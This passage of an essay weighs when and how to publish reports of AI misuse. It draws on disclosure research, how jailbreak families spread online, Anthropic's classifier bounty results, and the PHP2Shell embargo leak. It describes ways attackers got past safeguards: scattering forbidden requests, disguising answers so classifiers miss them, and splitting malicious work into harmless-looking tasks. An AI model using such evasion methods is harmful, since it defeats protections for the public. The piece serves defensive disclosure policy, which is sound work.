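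The figure of 100,000 is a maximum, and the 18 flaws are unusual because attackers had already found them worth exploiting. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites estimates that attackers exploit only about 15% of public flaws, and that a few flaws account for most attacks. The method also detected only files that Symantec eventually linked to a flaw, so it may have missed some early attacks and overstated the increase. Finally, the study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so it can't show how many of the many attackers who began exploiting the flaws after disclosure would have done so anyway.

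Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared security flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through coordinated disclosure, which they also call limited disclosure, in a 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms and summarised the results for the LSE Business Review.

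Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms. The attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same as under limited disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that publicity had also made defenders act faster, so attackers gave up on the flaw and moved to others. The researchers didn't conclude that limited disclosure was better.

This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random. People may choose full disclosure for particular kinds of flaws, such as those a software maker has ignored after a private report. An alert also records an attempt, which may have done no damage. If the result applies to jailbreaks, publishing one immediately would lead to more attempts at first, and the attempts would end sooner only if developers had a fix to install.

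For some flaws, publicity can't explain the first attacks. The security firm VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for about 29% of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, up from about 24% in 2024, according to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*. Even then, a report could still have helped a second group of attackers, as it appears to have done for the flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied.

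### How jailbreaks spread online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how jailbreaks spread during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets up to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families.

Most families of jailbreak prompts disappeared quickly. About 91% contained fewer than nine prompts, and an average of two accounts shared them over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues thought these families might have spread further and lasted longer because they were more effective, since users pass on prompts that work and write their own variants. A jailbreak typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days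 later.

One family of prompts, which started on Discord, took much longer to spread, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The researchers found comments in which users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They evidently cared more about keeping a working method than about getting credit for it.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept improving and sharing them for more than 100 days, so a few dedicated people did much of the lasting work. This is good evidence that people copy and adapt jailbreaks when they can see the text. It also fits the idea that learning the method is what matters, since the jailbreak families consist of shared wording.

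However, the study counted posts, not how often people used the prompts, and it didn't test whether news stories or research papers set off new waves. The websites provided over 75% of the jailbreaks in its sample from September 2023 onwards, but Discord was again a major source of the jailbreaks that *PrompTrend* collected later. The two studies monitored different communities, so this doesn't establish that users moved back to Discord.

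The most useful measurement would be how often people tried a jailbreak before and after a report described it, compared with similar jailbreaks that stayed private. AI companies could make this comparison with their own records, much as Mitra and Ransbotham used firms' alerts. Outsiders who see only public posts can't, because copycats don't have to post about their attempts.

### The Grok images of January 2026

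In the largest recent case of visible imitation, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok for sexualised images, often of real people, using a feature launched on December 29, 2025. *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the trend peaked on January 2, 2026, with 199,612 requests that day, according to an analysis by the firm Peryton Intelligence. On January 9, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that, five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

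The most widely quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days and used an AI tool to help classify them. About 65% were sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of them depicted children. The Decoder also gives a figure of at least 1.8 million, which covers only images of women over nine days.

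OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The CCDH's data can't support that because, as Engadget points out, the group didn't examine the prompts and so couldn't distinguish altered photographs of real people from images created from a description alone. The CCDH's count also measures something different from Peryton's, since 3 million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, which is more than Peryton's figure for the busiest day.

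Several things could have spread the practice. Grok posted the images publicly, so anyone who saw one learned what the tool would do. When the user's request was also visible, other people could copy its wording. News coverage could have informed people who hadn't seen the posts. The launch of the feature could also explain the spread, because it made the images easy to produce and many people may have tried it without imitating anyone.

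The timing is weak evidence against news coverage as the main cause. Requests peaked four days after the launch and a week before the first restriction, which followed a public outcry. If coverage had been driving most requests, they would probably have kept rising as the outcry grew. The CCDH's estimate can't have caused the peak, because it covers images made up to January 8. The visibility of the images and the ease of using the tool are therefore more plausible causes. Daily totals don't show what each user had seen, so testing this would require records of the images and posts people viewed before their first request.

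The case is also a poor guide to what happens after a technical report. The images themselves were the publicity, and users saw them in the same application that could make more. Users needed little skill, so withholding the prompts from a report would have protected hardly anyone while the feature remained available.

### Technical reports with few readers

News about a celebrity or a massacre reaches millions of people, so it can have a measurable effect even if it influences very few of them. A technical misuse report may have only a few thousand readers, mostly researchers and engineers. If 2,000 people read it and one in a thousand wants to misuse a model, it directly reaches two potential copycats. That is too few to show up in statistics, but it may still matter if the attack could kill many people.

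Even a report with few readers may spread a jailbreak widely, because one reader can post the prompt where people look for jailbreaks, such as a Reddit forum that had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. The size of the report's own readership then doesn't matter, because attackers can get the prompt without reading the report. A short prompt is easy to repost, whereas a general account of an attacker's methods is harder to turn into a working attack.

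The most likely effect of a technical report is therefore that readers learn how to carry out an attack, and this effect has the best support. After coverage that reported a particular method, deaths by that method rose more than total deaths. Attackers exploited software flaws sooner when the flaws had been fully disclosed, and internet users copied the wording of jailbreaks. The criminologist Ray Surette's work, as summarised in *When severe violence becomes a script*, helps explain why. He found that a minority of prisoners described trying a crime they had seen depicted, and that they had usually borrowed a technique. He concluded that copycat crime is more common when people commit crimes for practical gain, because the media can give them usable instructions. It is rarer in violence that expresses anger or hatred, because few people want to commit such violence.

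Much AI misuse, such as fraud, is for practical gain, and a jailbreak is an instruction people can use. Many people also want to try jailbreaks, as Grosse and Ebert's survey suggested, but far fewer want to attack others with a biological weapon. If Surette is right, a published fraud technique would produce many copycats and a published weapons jailbreak very few, although those few could do far more harm. However, his evidence is limited because it relies on what prisoners remember and are willing to admit. The wider literature on copycat crime is largely anecdotal.

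It's harder to tell how much people gain from learning only that an attack is possible, because publicity usually reveals the method at the same time. News of a new suicide method makes people aware of it and gives them some idea of what to do, and a notice about a software flaw often does the same. The Grok case comes closest to isolating the effect, since the tool was so easy to use that seeing a result was almost enough to know how to make one. For jailbreaks, the effect of knowing that an attack is possible is probably small unless a report reveals the first failure of a safeguard that had seemed too strong to be worth attacking.

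Desire for attention is the least supported explanation for AI copycats. The celebrity studies suggest that people identify with someone they admire, which is different from wanting fame, and the study that used the timing of shootings to test for fame-seeking found no evidence of it. Some shooters do treat earlier killers as role models. But few attackers would expect a technical report to make them famous, and those who want recognition for a jailbreak can already get it by posting on X. A report can still easily remove this incentive by leaving out a criminal's name or online alias, which engineers don't need to fix the safeguard.

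## Whether the weakness can be fixed before attackers learn of it

If the main danger of a misuse report is that readers learn a method, delaying the report helps most when someone stops the method from working in the meantime. Software companies can usually do that with a patch. For a jailbreak, the value of delay depends on how well the developer can repair the safeguard and how soon an attacker finds the weakness or someone leaks it.

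### Patching software and repairing a safeguard

A software flaw is usually a mistake in identifiable code. A programmer can correct the mistake and check that every attack that relied on it now fails. In October 2026, for example, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, fixed a flaw that let strangers run their own code on a server. The repair changed 390 files, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. But it removed the cause, so a site that installs it is safe from every version of that attack.

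A jailbreak rarely results from a single mistake. A language model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so it tends to refuse similar ones. Jailbreaks are inputs that this tendency doesn't cover, and nobody can list them all. Developers have three main remedies.

Developers can **retrain the model** on the jailbreak and its variants, paired with refusals. This changes the model itself, but they have to test and release a new version, which may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack.

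Developers can add **classifiers**, separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block anything forbidden. They can update these without changing the main model. A classifier that recognises weapons advice may also stop new jailbreaks, because it detects the subject of the conversation rather than the trick. It's less useful against the fraudster's polite business letter, which has no forbidden subject.

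They can also **ban the account**. This interrupts one attacker, who may open another account or pass the prompt to someone else. For misuse without a jailbreak, a ban may be the only remedy.

Each remedy can block a particular wording of a jailbreak without stopping the method behind it. Blocking an exact prompt is easy, but the attacker can then reword it, as the users in Shen and colleagues' study did. To stop the method, the developer has to anticipate the other prompts it could produce. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed a jailbreak even though a reader of the published prompt could reword it in an hour so that it works again. Before publishing, someone should test reworded versions as well as the original.

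### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public evidence on repair comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, presented a defence against universal jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on artificial conversations, using written rules (the "constitution") about what to block. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's answer as the model produced it.

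A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two types of attack that got past this arrangement. In one, the attacker scattered a forbidden request among harmless-looking material. In the other, the model disguised its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer might not understand it. Anthropic responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Training on more examples of the same attacks might have blocked some variants, but a classifier that never sees the prompt can't decode an answer that only makes sense alongside it.

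To compare the designs, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with a single general strategy. Language models wrote a checklist for each question and graded the answers against it. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes grading instructions to look for technical depth and concrete steps as well as relevant keywords. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many items as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

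| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | None in the bounty programme |

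The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. At the old design's rate, participants would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be luck. The two-stage result is stronger, with five found compared with about 11 expected at the old rate. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants also estimated their own hours.

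Anthropic then built a version for everyday use that needs less computation. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces as it writes. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage examines it with both a probe and a separate classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage because a flag there leads to further checking, not a refusal. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

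A safeguard also has to be practical to run. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one exchange in 260, and required 23% more computing. The new one flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000, when Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing used by the first exchange classifier, which had needed about 50% more than the old design. If the old design in that comparison used as much computing as the one published in 2025, the new system adds about 1%. Companies have less excuse for leaving a jailbreak unfixed when the fix requires so little computing and flags so little traffic, though the tests cover only weapons questions and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

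These results measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard, not how long the safeguard will last. Finding a high-risk vulnerability in the two-stage design took only 33 hours on average, which a determined attacker can work in a week. The UK AI Security Institute's times for breaking leading models, reported by Davies, were shorter still. The final version did better than any of the others, which suggests that repairs make the next attack harder but don't stop attacks altogether.

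Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasive attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive bad advice, but the large gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

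### Other companies' models and downloaded copies

A method that works on one company's model may work on another's because developers build their models in similar ways. They train them on much of the same public text, teach them to follow instructions, and then teach them to refuse some of those instructions. A method that exploits the conflict between following and refusing instructions may therefore work on models from different companies. The exact wording is less likely to transfer than the method, particularly if the companies use different classifiers. Barton-Cooper's success against two of four leading models with combinations of public techniques is consistent with this.

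An embargo on a shared jailbreak should therefore last until the slowest company has fixed it, or at least the slowest one still working on a fix. Attackers can work out a software flaw from its patch, but a company that runs its model on its own computers doesn't release its fix. Attackers can see that an old prompt has stopped working, but they can't inspect the new classifier. So the first company to fix a shared jailbreak exposes its competitors less than the first software maker to patch a shared flaw.

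None of this helps with a model whose *weights*, the numbers it computes with, are available for download. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Classifiers run alongside the model, so people who run their own copy can leave them out. They can also retrain the copy to stop refusing, and the developer has no account to ban.

Old software has a similar problem. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch. Most website owners would want the patch if they knew about it, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants the unrepaired version and can keep it forever. Waiting for a fix makes no sense in that case, though a delay may still give the developer time to warn others or change an unreleased model.

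### How often someone else finds the same weakness

Keeping a jailbreak secret during an embargo protects users only if attackers don't find it themselves. Researchers have estimated this risk of *rediscovery* for software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that more than one party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had estimated rediscovery rates between 1% and 9%.

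These are the revised figures. The first version relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates, which included reports from Google's automated testing and repeated reports by one person. After the researchers checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. If that holds elsewhere, much of the risk falls early in a 90-day embargo, and cutting the last 30 days reduces the risk less than one might expect.

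Flaws that nobody reports seem to stay secret for much longer. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by the research organisation RAND in the same year, studied more than 200 undisclosed, unpatched flaws from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before detection, and the public still didn't know about 40% of them. The median time to build a working attack was 22 days.

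The two studies needn't conflict. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the software's maker, often for a reward, and popular browsers attract many such people. They also point out that groups look for different flaws depending on their skill, so an expert may find a flaw that few others could. Both approaches can miss an attacker who finds a flaw and tells no one, which is the case that matters most here.

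Both studies also predate AI tools that search code for flaws. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP project noticed signs of the PHP flaw, but the team knew of no way to turn it into an attack. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif and OpenAI both independently reported the same underlying cause on August 11, 2026. Another firm, Wiz, reported it 13 days later. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so their searches were connected, and one case can't establish a new rate of rediscovery. But it suggests that the 2017 estimates of that rate are too low for software that several AI-assisted teams are examining at once.

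There seems to be no comparable estimate for jailbreaks. One difficulty is deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Herr and colleagues count a closely related flaw as a rediscovery if it is functionally identical to the original. By that standard, two differently worded prompts that use the same method would count, so rediscovery could be common even if nobody writes the same prompt twice. Developers could measure rediscovery by counting how many bounty reports describe a method they already know.

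### A model of when delay helps

A simple model shows how repair and rediscovery combine. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness on day 0 and publishes it on day *T*, and the system goes out of service on day *L*. The expected harm is

*H*(*T*) = ∫ (0 to *T*) *a* · *p*(*t*) · *u*(*t*) d*t* + ∫ (*T* to *L*) *b* · *u*(*t*) d*t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the share of the system still exposed on day *t*. It is 1 before any repair and 0 after a complete one. Before publication, harm occurs only if an attacker has rediscovered the weakness, and it is then *a* per day. The chance of rediscovery by day *t* is *p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the daily rate of rediscovery. After publication, the harm is *b* per day.

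As an invented example, let *L* = 365, *r* = 0.01, *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, so the daily harm is ten times greater after publication than after rediscovery. The chance of rediscovery is 26% by day 30 and 59% by day 90. If the company completes a fix on day 30 and the researcher publishes on day 90, only the first 30 days count, and the harm is 30 − 100 × (1 − e^(−0.3)), or about 4.

| Repair | Publication | Expected harm |
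|---|---|---|
| Complete on day 30 | Day 90 | 4 |
| Complete on day 30 | Day 0 | 300 |
| Day 30, but a fifth of the exposure remains | Day 90 | 559 |
| Day 30, but a fifth of the exposure remains | Never | 57 |
| None | Day 90 | 2,781 |
| None | Never | 268 |

The rows with a partial repair are probably the closest to a jailbreak. Even if a fix removes four fifths of the exposure, publishing afterwards still does about ten times as much harm as staying silent, because what remains is open to everyone for another 275 days.

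Silence is never worse than publication in this model. Postponing publication by one day replaces a day of harm at rate *b* with a day at rate *a* · *p*(*t*), which is lower whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Changing the rediscovery rate doesn't reverse this. If the chance of rediscovery over the whole year were only 12.7%, permanent silence about an unfixed weakness would lead to a harm of about 24 instead of 268. Silence loses its advantage only if attackers certainly have the method already and publication doesn't increase the harm they do, which is roughly true of a jailbreak that has circulated for months.

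The result depends on the assumption that the researcher's choice doesn't affect when the company repairs the weakness, which supporters of full disclosure and of deadlines would dispute. Suppose a company would never repair the weakness if left alone but would meet a 90-day deadline to avoid embarrassment. The harm is then about 31, compared with 268 if the researcher stays silent. If the company ignores the deadline and acts only after publication, publishing still does less harm than silence, but only if a complete fix follows within about 24 days.

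In the model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a planner acting in the public interest chooses how long to protect a company from disclosure, and the company responds to that choice when it works on the patch. The length of the protected period therefore influences both the speed and the quality of the patch. This is why a body such as CERT/CC can reduce total harm by setting a deadline, which it could not do in a model where the repair date is fixed.

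The quality of the fix is the greater worry for jailbreaks. If a company under a deadline blocks only the reported wording, the weakness is only partly repaired before publication, a loss of 559 in the invented example. A better deadline would require the company to stop a set of reworded attacks too, preferably ones it had not seen.

The model leaves out many possible benefits of publication, such as teaching other developers or letting potential victims protect themselves. It also treats the harm per day as constant, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. And it assumes that the researcher controls the date of publication.

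### The PHP embargo of October 2026

The PHP team lost control of that date. After the reports of August 11, fixing the flaw became the top priority for everyone who worked on security at the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays many of the language's developers. Since 2024, the team had spent months on possible fixes without settling on one, because each risked breaking existing websites or third-party extensions, or enabling other attacks. The foundation called that delay a "structural failure". According to Daubois, a member of the security team, the fix was proposed on September 25 and finalized on October 18. The team planned to publish it on October 22 with the fix for a second, related flaw.

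On October 20, rumours and screenshots began to circulate online, and a security firm publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif had also posted a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build the attack, according to the foundation's account in Greig. Early the next day another firm, Chainguard, released software containing the fix, which it had received in advance so that it could protect its customers promptly. Attackers could now study the fix before other PHP users had it. The team published later that day, 71 days after the August reports and a day ahead of schedule.

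The danger may have begun before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, three days before the rumours. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes an observation from that day to Amazon. Someone had either rediscovered a flaw or heard about it privately, and the people keeping the embargo could not easily have known which.

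The leak hurt defenders too, because the rumours gave poor instructions. Daubois writes that they were right about the severity of the problem but wrong about most of the details. The most commonly recommended temporary protection applied to only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he had read mentioned the protection that the official notice listed first for the more serious flaw. A broken embargo can therefore leave the public with a vague warning and bad advice while the people who have good advice are still bound to silence. The team could have reduced this problem by agreeing in advance on a short public notice to release as soon as anything leaked.

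Attack attempts surged after the patch came out, but most failed. By October 26, one laboratory's decoy systems had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys set up to be easy targets. There was no confirmed public report of a break-in at a real organisation, and one security firm had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were connected to an attack on a European government agency. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records the first success against the company's decoys on October 28, a week after the patch.

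On the same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attacks in four countries had compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. The mass break-ins that many people had feared had still not happened, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins can't settle that question, because the alarm led people to install the patch and take hundreds of websites offline, which may have prevented such attacks.

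The embargo failed after the repair was finished, and the repair came out only about 23 hours after the first rumours. A leak in early September would have left websites exposed for weeks. Attackers also had to work out the method from hints, and none of the attack programs that the foundation examined on the first evening worked.

Attackers can use a leaked prompt immediately, so defenders would have less time. The PHP team had to keep its repair secret until everyone could install it, but the developer of an online model can block the reported wording within days, without telling anyone, and then use the rest of the embargo to work on the method. If the prompt leaks after that, attackers at least have to rewrite it before they can use it.

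## How much a report can leave out and still teach

The PHP embargo failed, and others will too. A leak does less damage if the report left out dangerous details that its readers didn't need. But a detail that one reader can ignore may be the only part that another can use.

### What each reader needs

An AI developer wants to know whether the attack works on its own model. The method is usually more useful for this than the exact prompt, because an engineer who understands the method can write and test dozens of similar prompts. If none of them works, though, the engineer can't tell whether the model resists the attack or the description left out something essential. Trying the original prompt would help settle that.

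A *network defender*, who protects an organisation's computers, usually has no AI model to repair, so the prompt that made a model write a malicious file is almost useless to them. Defenders look for *indicators of compromise*, the traces an attacker leaves behind, such as the internet addresses of the attacker's computers or the names of malicious files. They can search old records for these to find out whether the attacker has been in their network.

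Regulators and the public don't need the text of the attack. A regulator needs to know whom the attack harmed, which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what it did next. Members of the public need to recognise the fraud and know where to report it.

Researchers who study why safeguards fail need the most detail, including the prompts, the exact version of the model and its answers. They also need the failed attempts, since nobody can calculate a success rate from successes alone.

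The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements, of how useful each part of a misuse report is to people defending against the attack and to people who might copy it.

| Part of the report | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | High for the developer fixing the model and for researchers, low for others | High, because anyone can copy them |
| Method | High for all developers | High for skilled readers, lower for beginners |
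| Model and version | High, because developers can't reproduce the attack without them | Low, unless they point to a weakly guarded model |
| Safeguard that failed | High for developers and regulators | Moderate, because it shows where to push |
| Harmful output | Usually low | Almost none for a scam email, extreme for weapons instructions |
| Actor | High for the police and for companies searching their records | Low, apart from the fame |
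| Detection signal | High for anyone who can search for it | High for anyone who wants to avoid it |
| Harm | High for regulators and possible victims | Low, though it may show what pays |
| Remedy | High for everyone | Low, unless it explains how a new safeguard works |

It is usually easy to decide whether to print the harmful output. Defenders don't need to read weapons instructions if a qualified person has confirmed that they were dangerous. But a scam message can be worth printing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a golf-themed reply that a fraud network posted on Facebook. People who receive something similar can now recognise it, and a fraudster who reads it gains almost nothing.

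Companies could describe their remedies at little risk, but they are often vague about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In case after case, Anthropic writes that it banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards, but another developer can't learn from this what changed.

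The report is more informative about remedies that failed. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but this didn't affect the finished system, which ran on other models. Regulators can learn from these cases how little a ban may achieve, while attackers learn only that it's worth trying again, which most of them probably knew already.

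Anthropic also discloses how well some safeguards worked. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. Other developers can conclude that they should look for patterns across conversations. Attackers can conclude that they should split up their work, but several of the groups in the report were already doing this, so publishing it revealed little.

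### The complaint about missing indicators

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the attacks affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic (2025) code-named the operation GTG-2002 and said the AI had taken an active part in attacking victims' networks, rather than only giving advice.

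From these details, organisations in the affected sectors could learn that they were possible targets, and developers could learn to watch coding tools as closely as chatbots. The ransom figures are the amounts demanded, not paid, so readers can infer little from them about whether the scheme was profitable.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. The company attributed the campaign, GTG-1002, with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Stack, Anthropic said the targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic also claimed that Claude Code carried out the attack with little human help.

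Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), thought the report's practical effect "should likely be zero" because existing detection would probably catch the open-source tools involved. He suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being called out on this. CyberScoop reported that he also criticised the report for leaving outsiders little room to validate it.

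An article on Nspirement explained why leaving out the indicators mattered. An organisation needs them to check its records for the same tools and attacking computers, and so to infer that it was a victim of the same campaign. The article contrasted Anthropic's report with a recent one in which CISA and agencies in other countries published detailed indicators for Chinese state-sponsored espionage.

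The critics wanted indicators partly so that defenders could search for the attackers and partly so that outsiders could check Anthropic's account. Indicators are much more useful for searching than for checking. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how much of the work the AI had done. A list of internet addresses can show that an attacker was in a network, but not whether a person or a model issued the commands. Outsiders would need session records to check that, or at least a breakdown of what the human operators did.

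Leaving out the indicators probably did little to prevent copycats either, because nobody can work out how to repeat an attack from the address of a computer the attackers used. Publishing them could have told the group which of its computers the investigators had found, but delaying publication might have been enough to avoid that problem.

The most reusable part of the November report was its account of how the attackers had organised their work around an AI agent. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Some of them may have got the idea from the report. But free programs now offer much the same method, so its spread isn't good evidence that publication was to blame.

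Anthropic released more about the campaign in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explained that the attackers had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools so that it could carry out attacks as well as write code. The attackers had used 30 of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems. This was useful to people designing defences, but an organisation can't tell from a list of common techniques whether it was a victim. The paper also said that Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, which may help those partners but not a hospital outside the group.

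### What companies disclosed and withheld in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report included the kind of detail that critics had wanted in November 2025, though about different attackers. It gave internet addresses, domain names and the names of malicious programs. It also included snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to a news story carried by WDBO.

Anthropic gave different audiences different findings from its investigation of a network of fake dating apps. Claude had played fake users who outnumbered real ones by about three to one, and it had produced roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic published the domains and app identifiers. It separately told Apple and Google which publishers were behind the apps and how the apps had evaded their reviews. It also gave other AI companies the findings about their models, which the fraudsters had used for tasks such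 as creating profile pictures.

Ordinary readers still learned that the apps had behaved differently during review. This is an idea hazard, but a small one, since readers didn't get the instructions for doing it. Apple and Google needed those instructions, and only they could change the reviews.

The biology cases in the same report were harder to edit. Anthropic said it was withholding the names of institutions, countries, and specific biological agents and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it wasn't accusing them of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. Yet it named chikungunya in one case and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in another, and it described what the experiments were for.

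A virologist who knows the field might be able to guess whose project it was from the virus, the purpose and the approximate date. That could harm the scientists even if it didn't help anyone build a weapon. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic printed the online aliases of several criminals, which other companies can search for. Identifying details can therefore be worth publishing in one case and withholding in another.

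Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who had planned mass attacks using a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed an AI model had helped them find and exploit it. The company withheld the software's name from the public but told its makers about the flaw. Readers still learned that the software was a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, and that the flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check.

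Google explained that it suspected AI had helped write the attack program because the code had many instructional comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. Publishing these clues gave readers evidence to assess, which critics had found lacking in Anthropic's November report, but it also showed future attackers what to delete. That seems reasonable for clues this easy to remove, since careful attackers would probably remove them anyway. Publishing a clue that attackers didn't know they were leaving would be worse.

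The May edition also printed a short prompt in which an attacker told the model to act as a security expert. Google called the approach simple, and repeating an instruction that so many people would think of seems to pose little danger. A newer edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers who have moved from basic prompting to teams of AI agents.

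OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covered one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company identified a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and said Russian operatives seemed to control it through an invented person. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. People hired locally to do research for the center apparently didn't know who was behind it.

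The name of the organisation may be the most useful detail in that account. An editor can use it to check whether the newspaper has ever relied on the center's research, and the center's employees can find out whom they were working for. A rival propagandist can't do much with the name. An engineer repairing a safeguard would barely need it. The engineer would most need the prompt, which would be of little use to the editor.

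### Ways to remove detail

Authors can replace a dangerous field with something less precise instead of deleting it. The simplest replacement is a paraphrase, such as "the attacker gave a false reason for the request". Readers then understand roughly what happened without getting text they can paste into a chatbot.

A close paraphrase of a jailbreak may keep enough detail for a skilled reader, perhaps with the help of another AI model, to turn it back into a working prompt. A looser paraphrase hides the method, but then other developers can't reproduce it. Because jailbreaks can depend on small details of wording, a developer whose reconstruction fails can't conclude that its model is safe.

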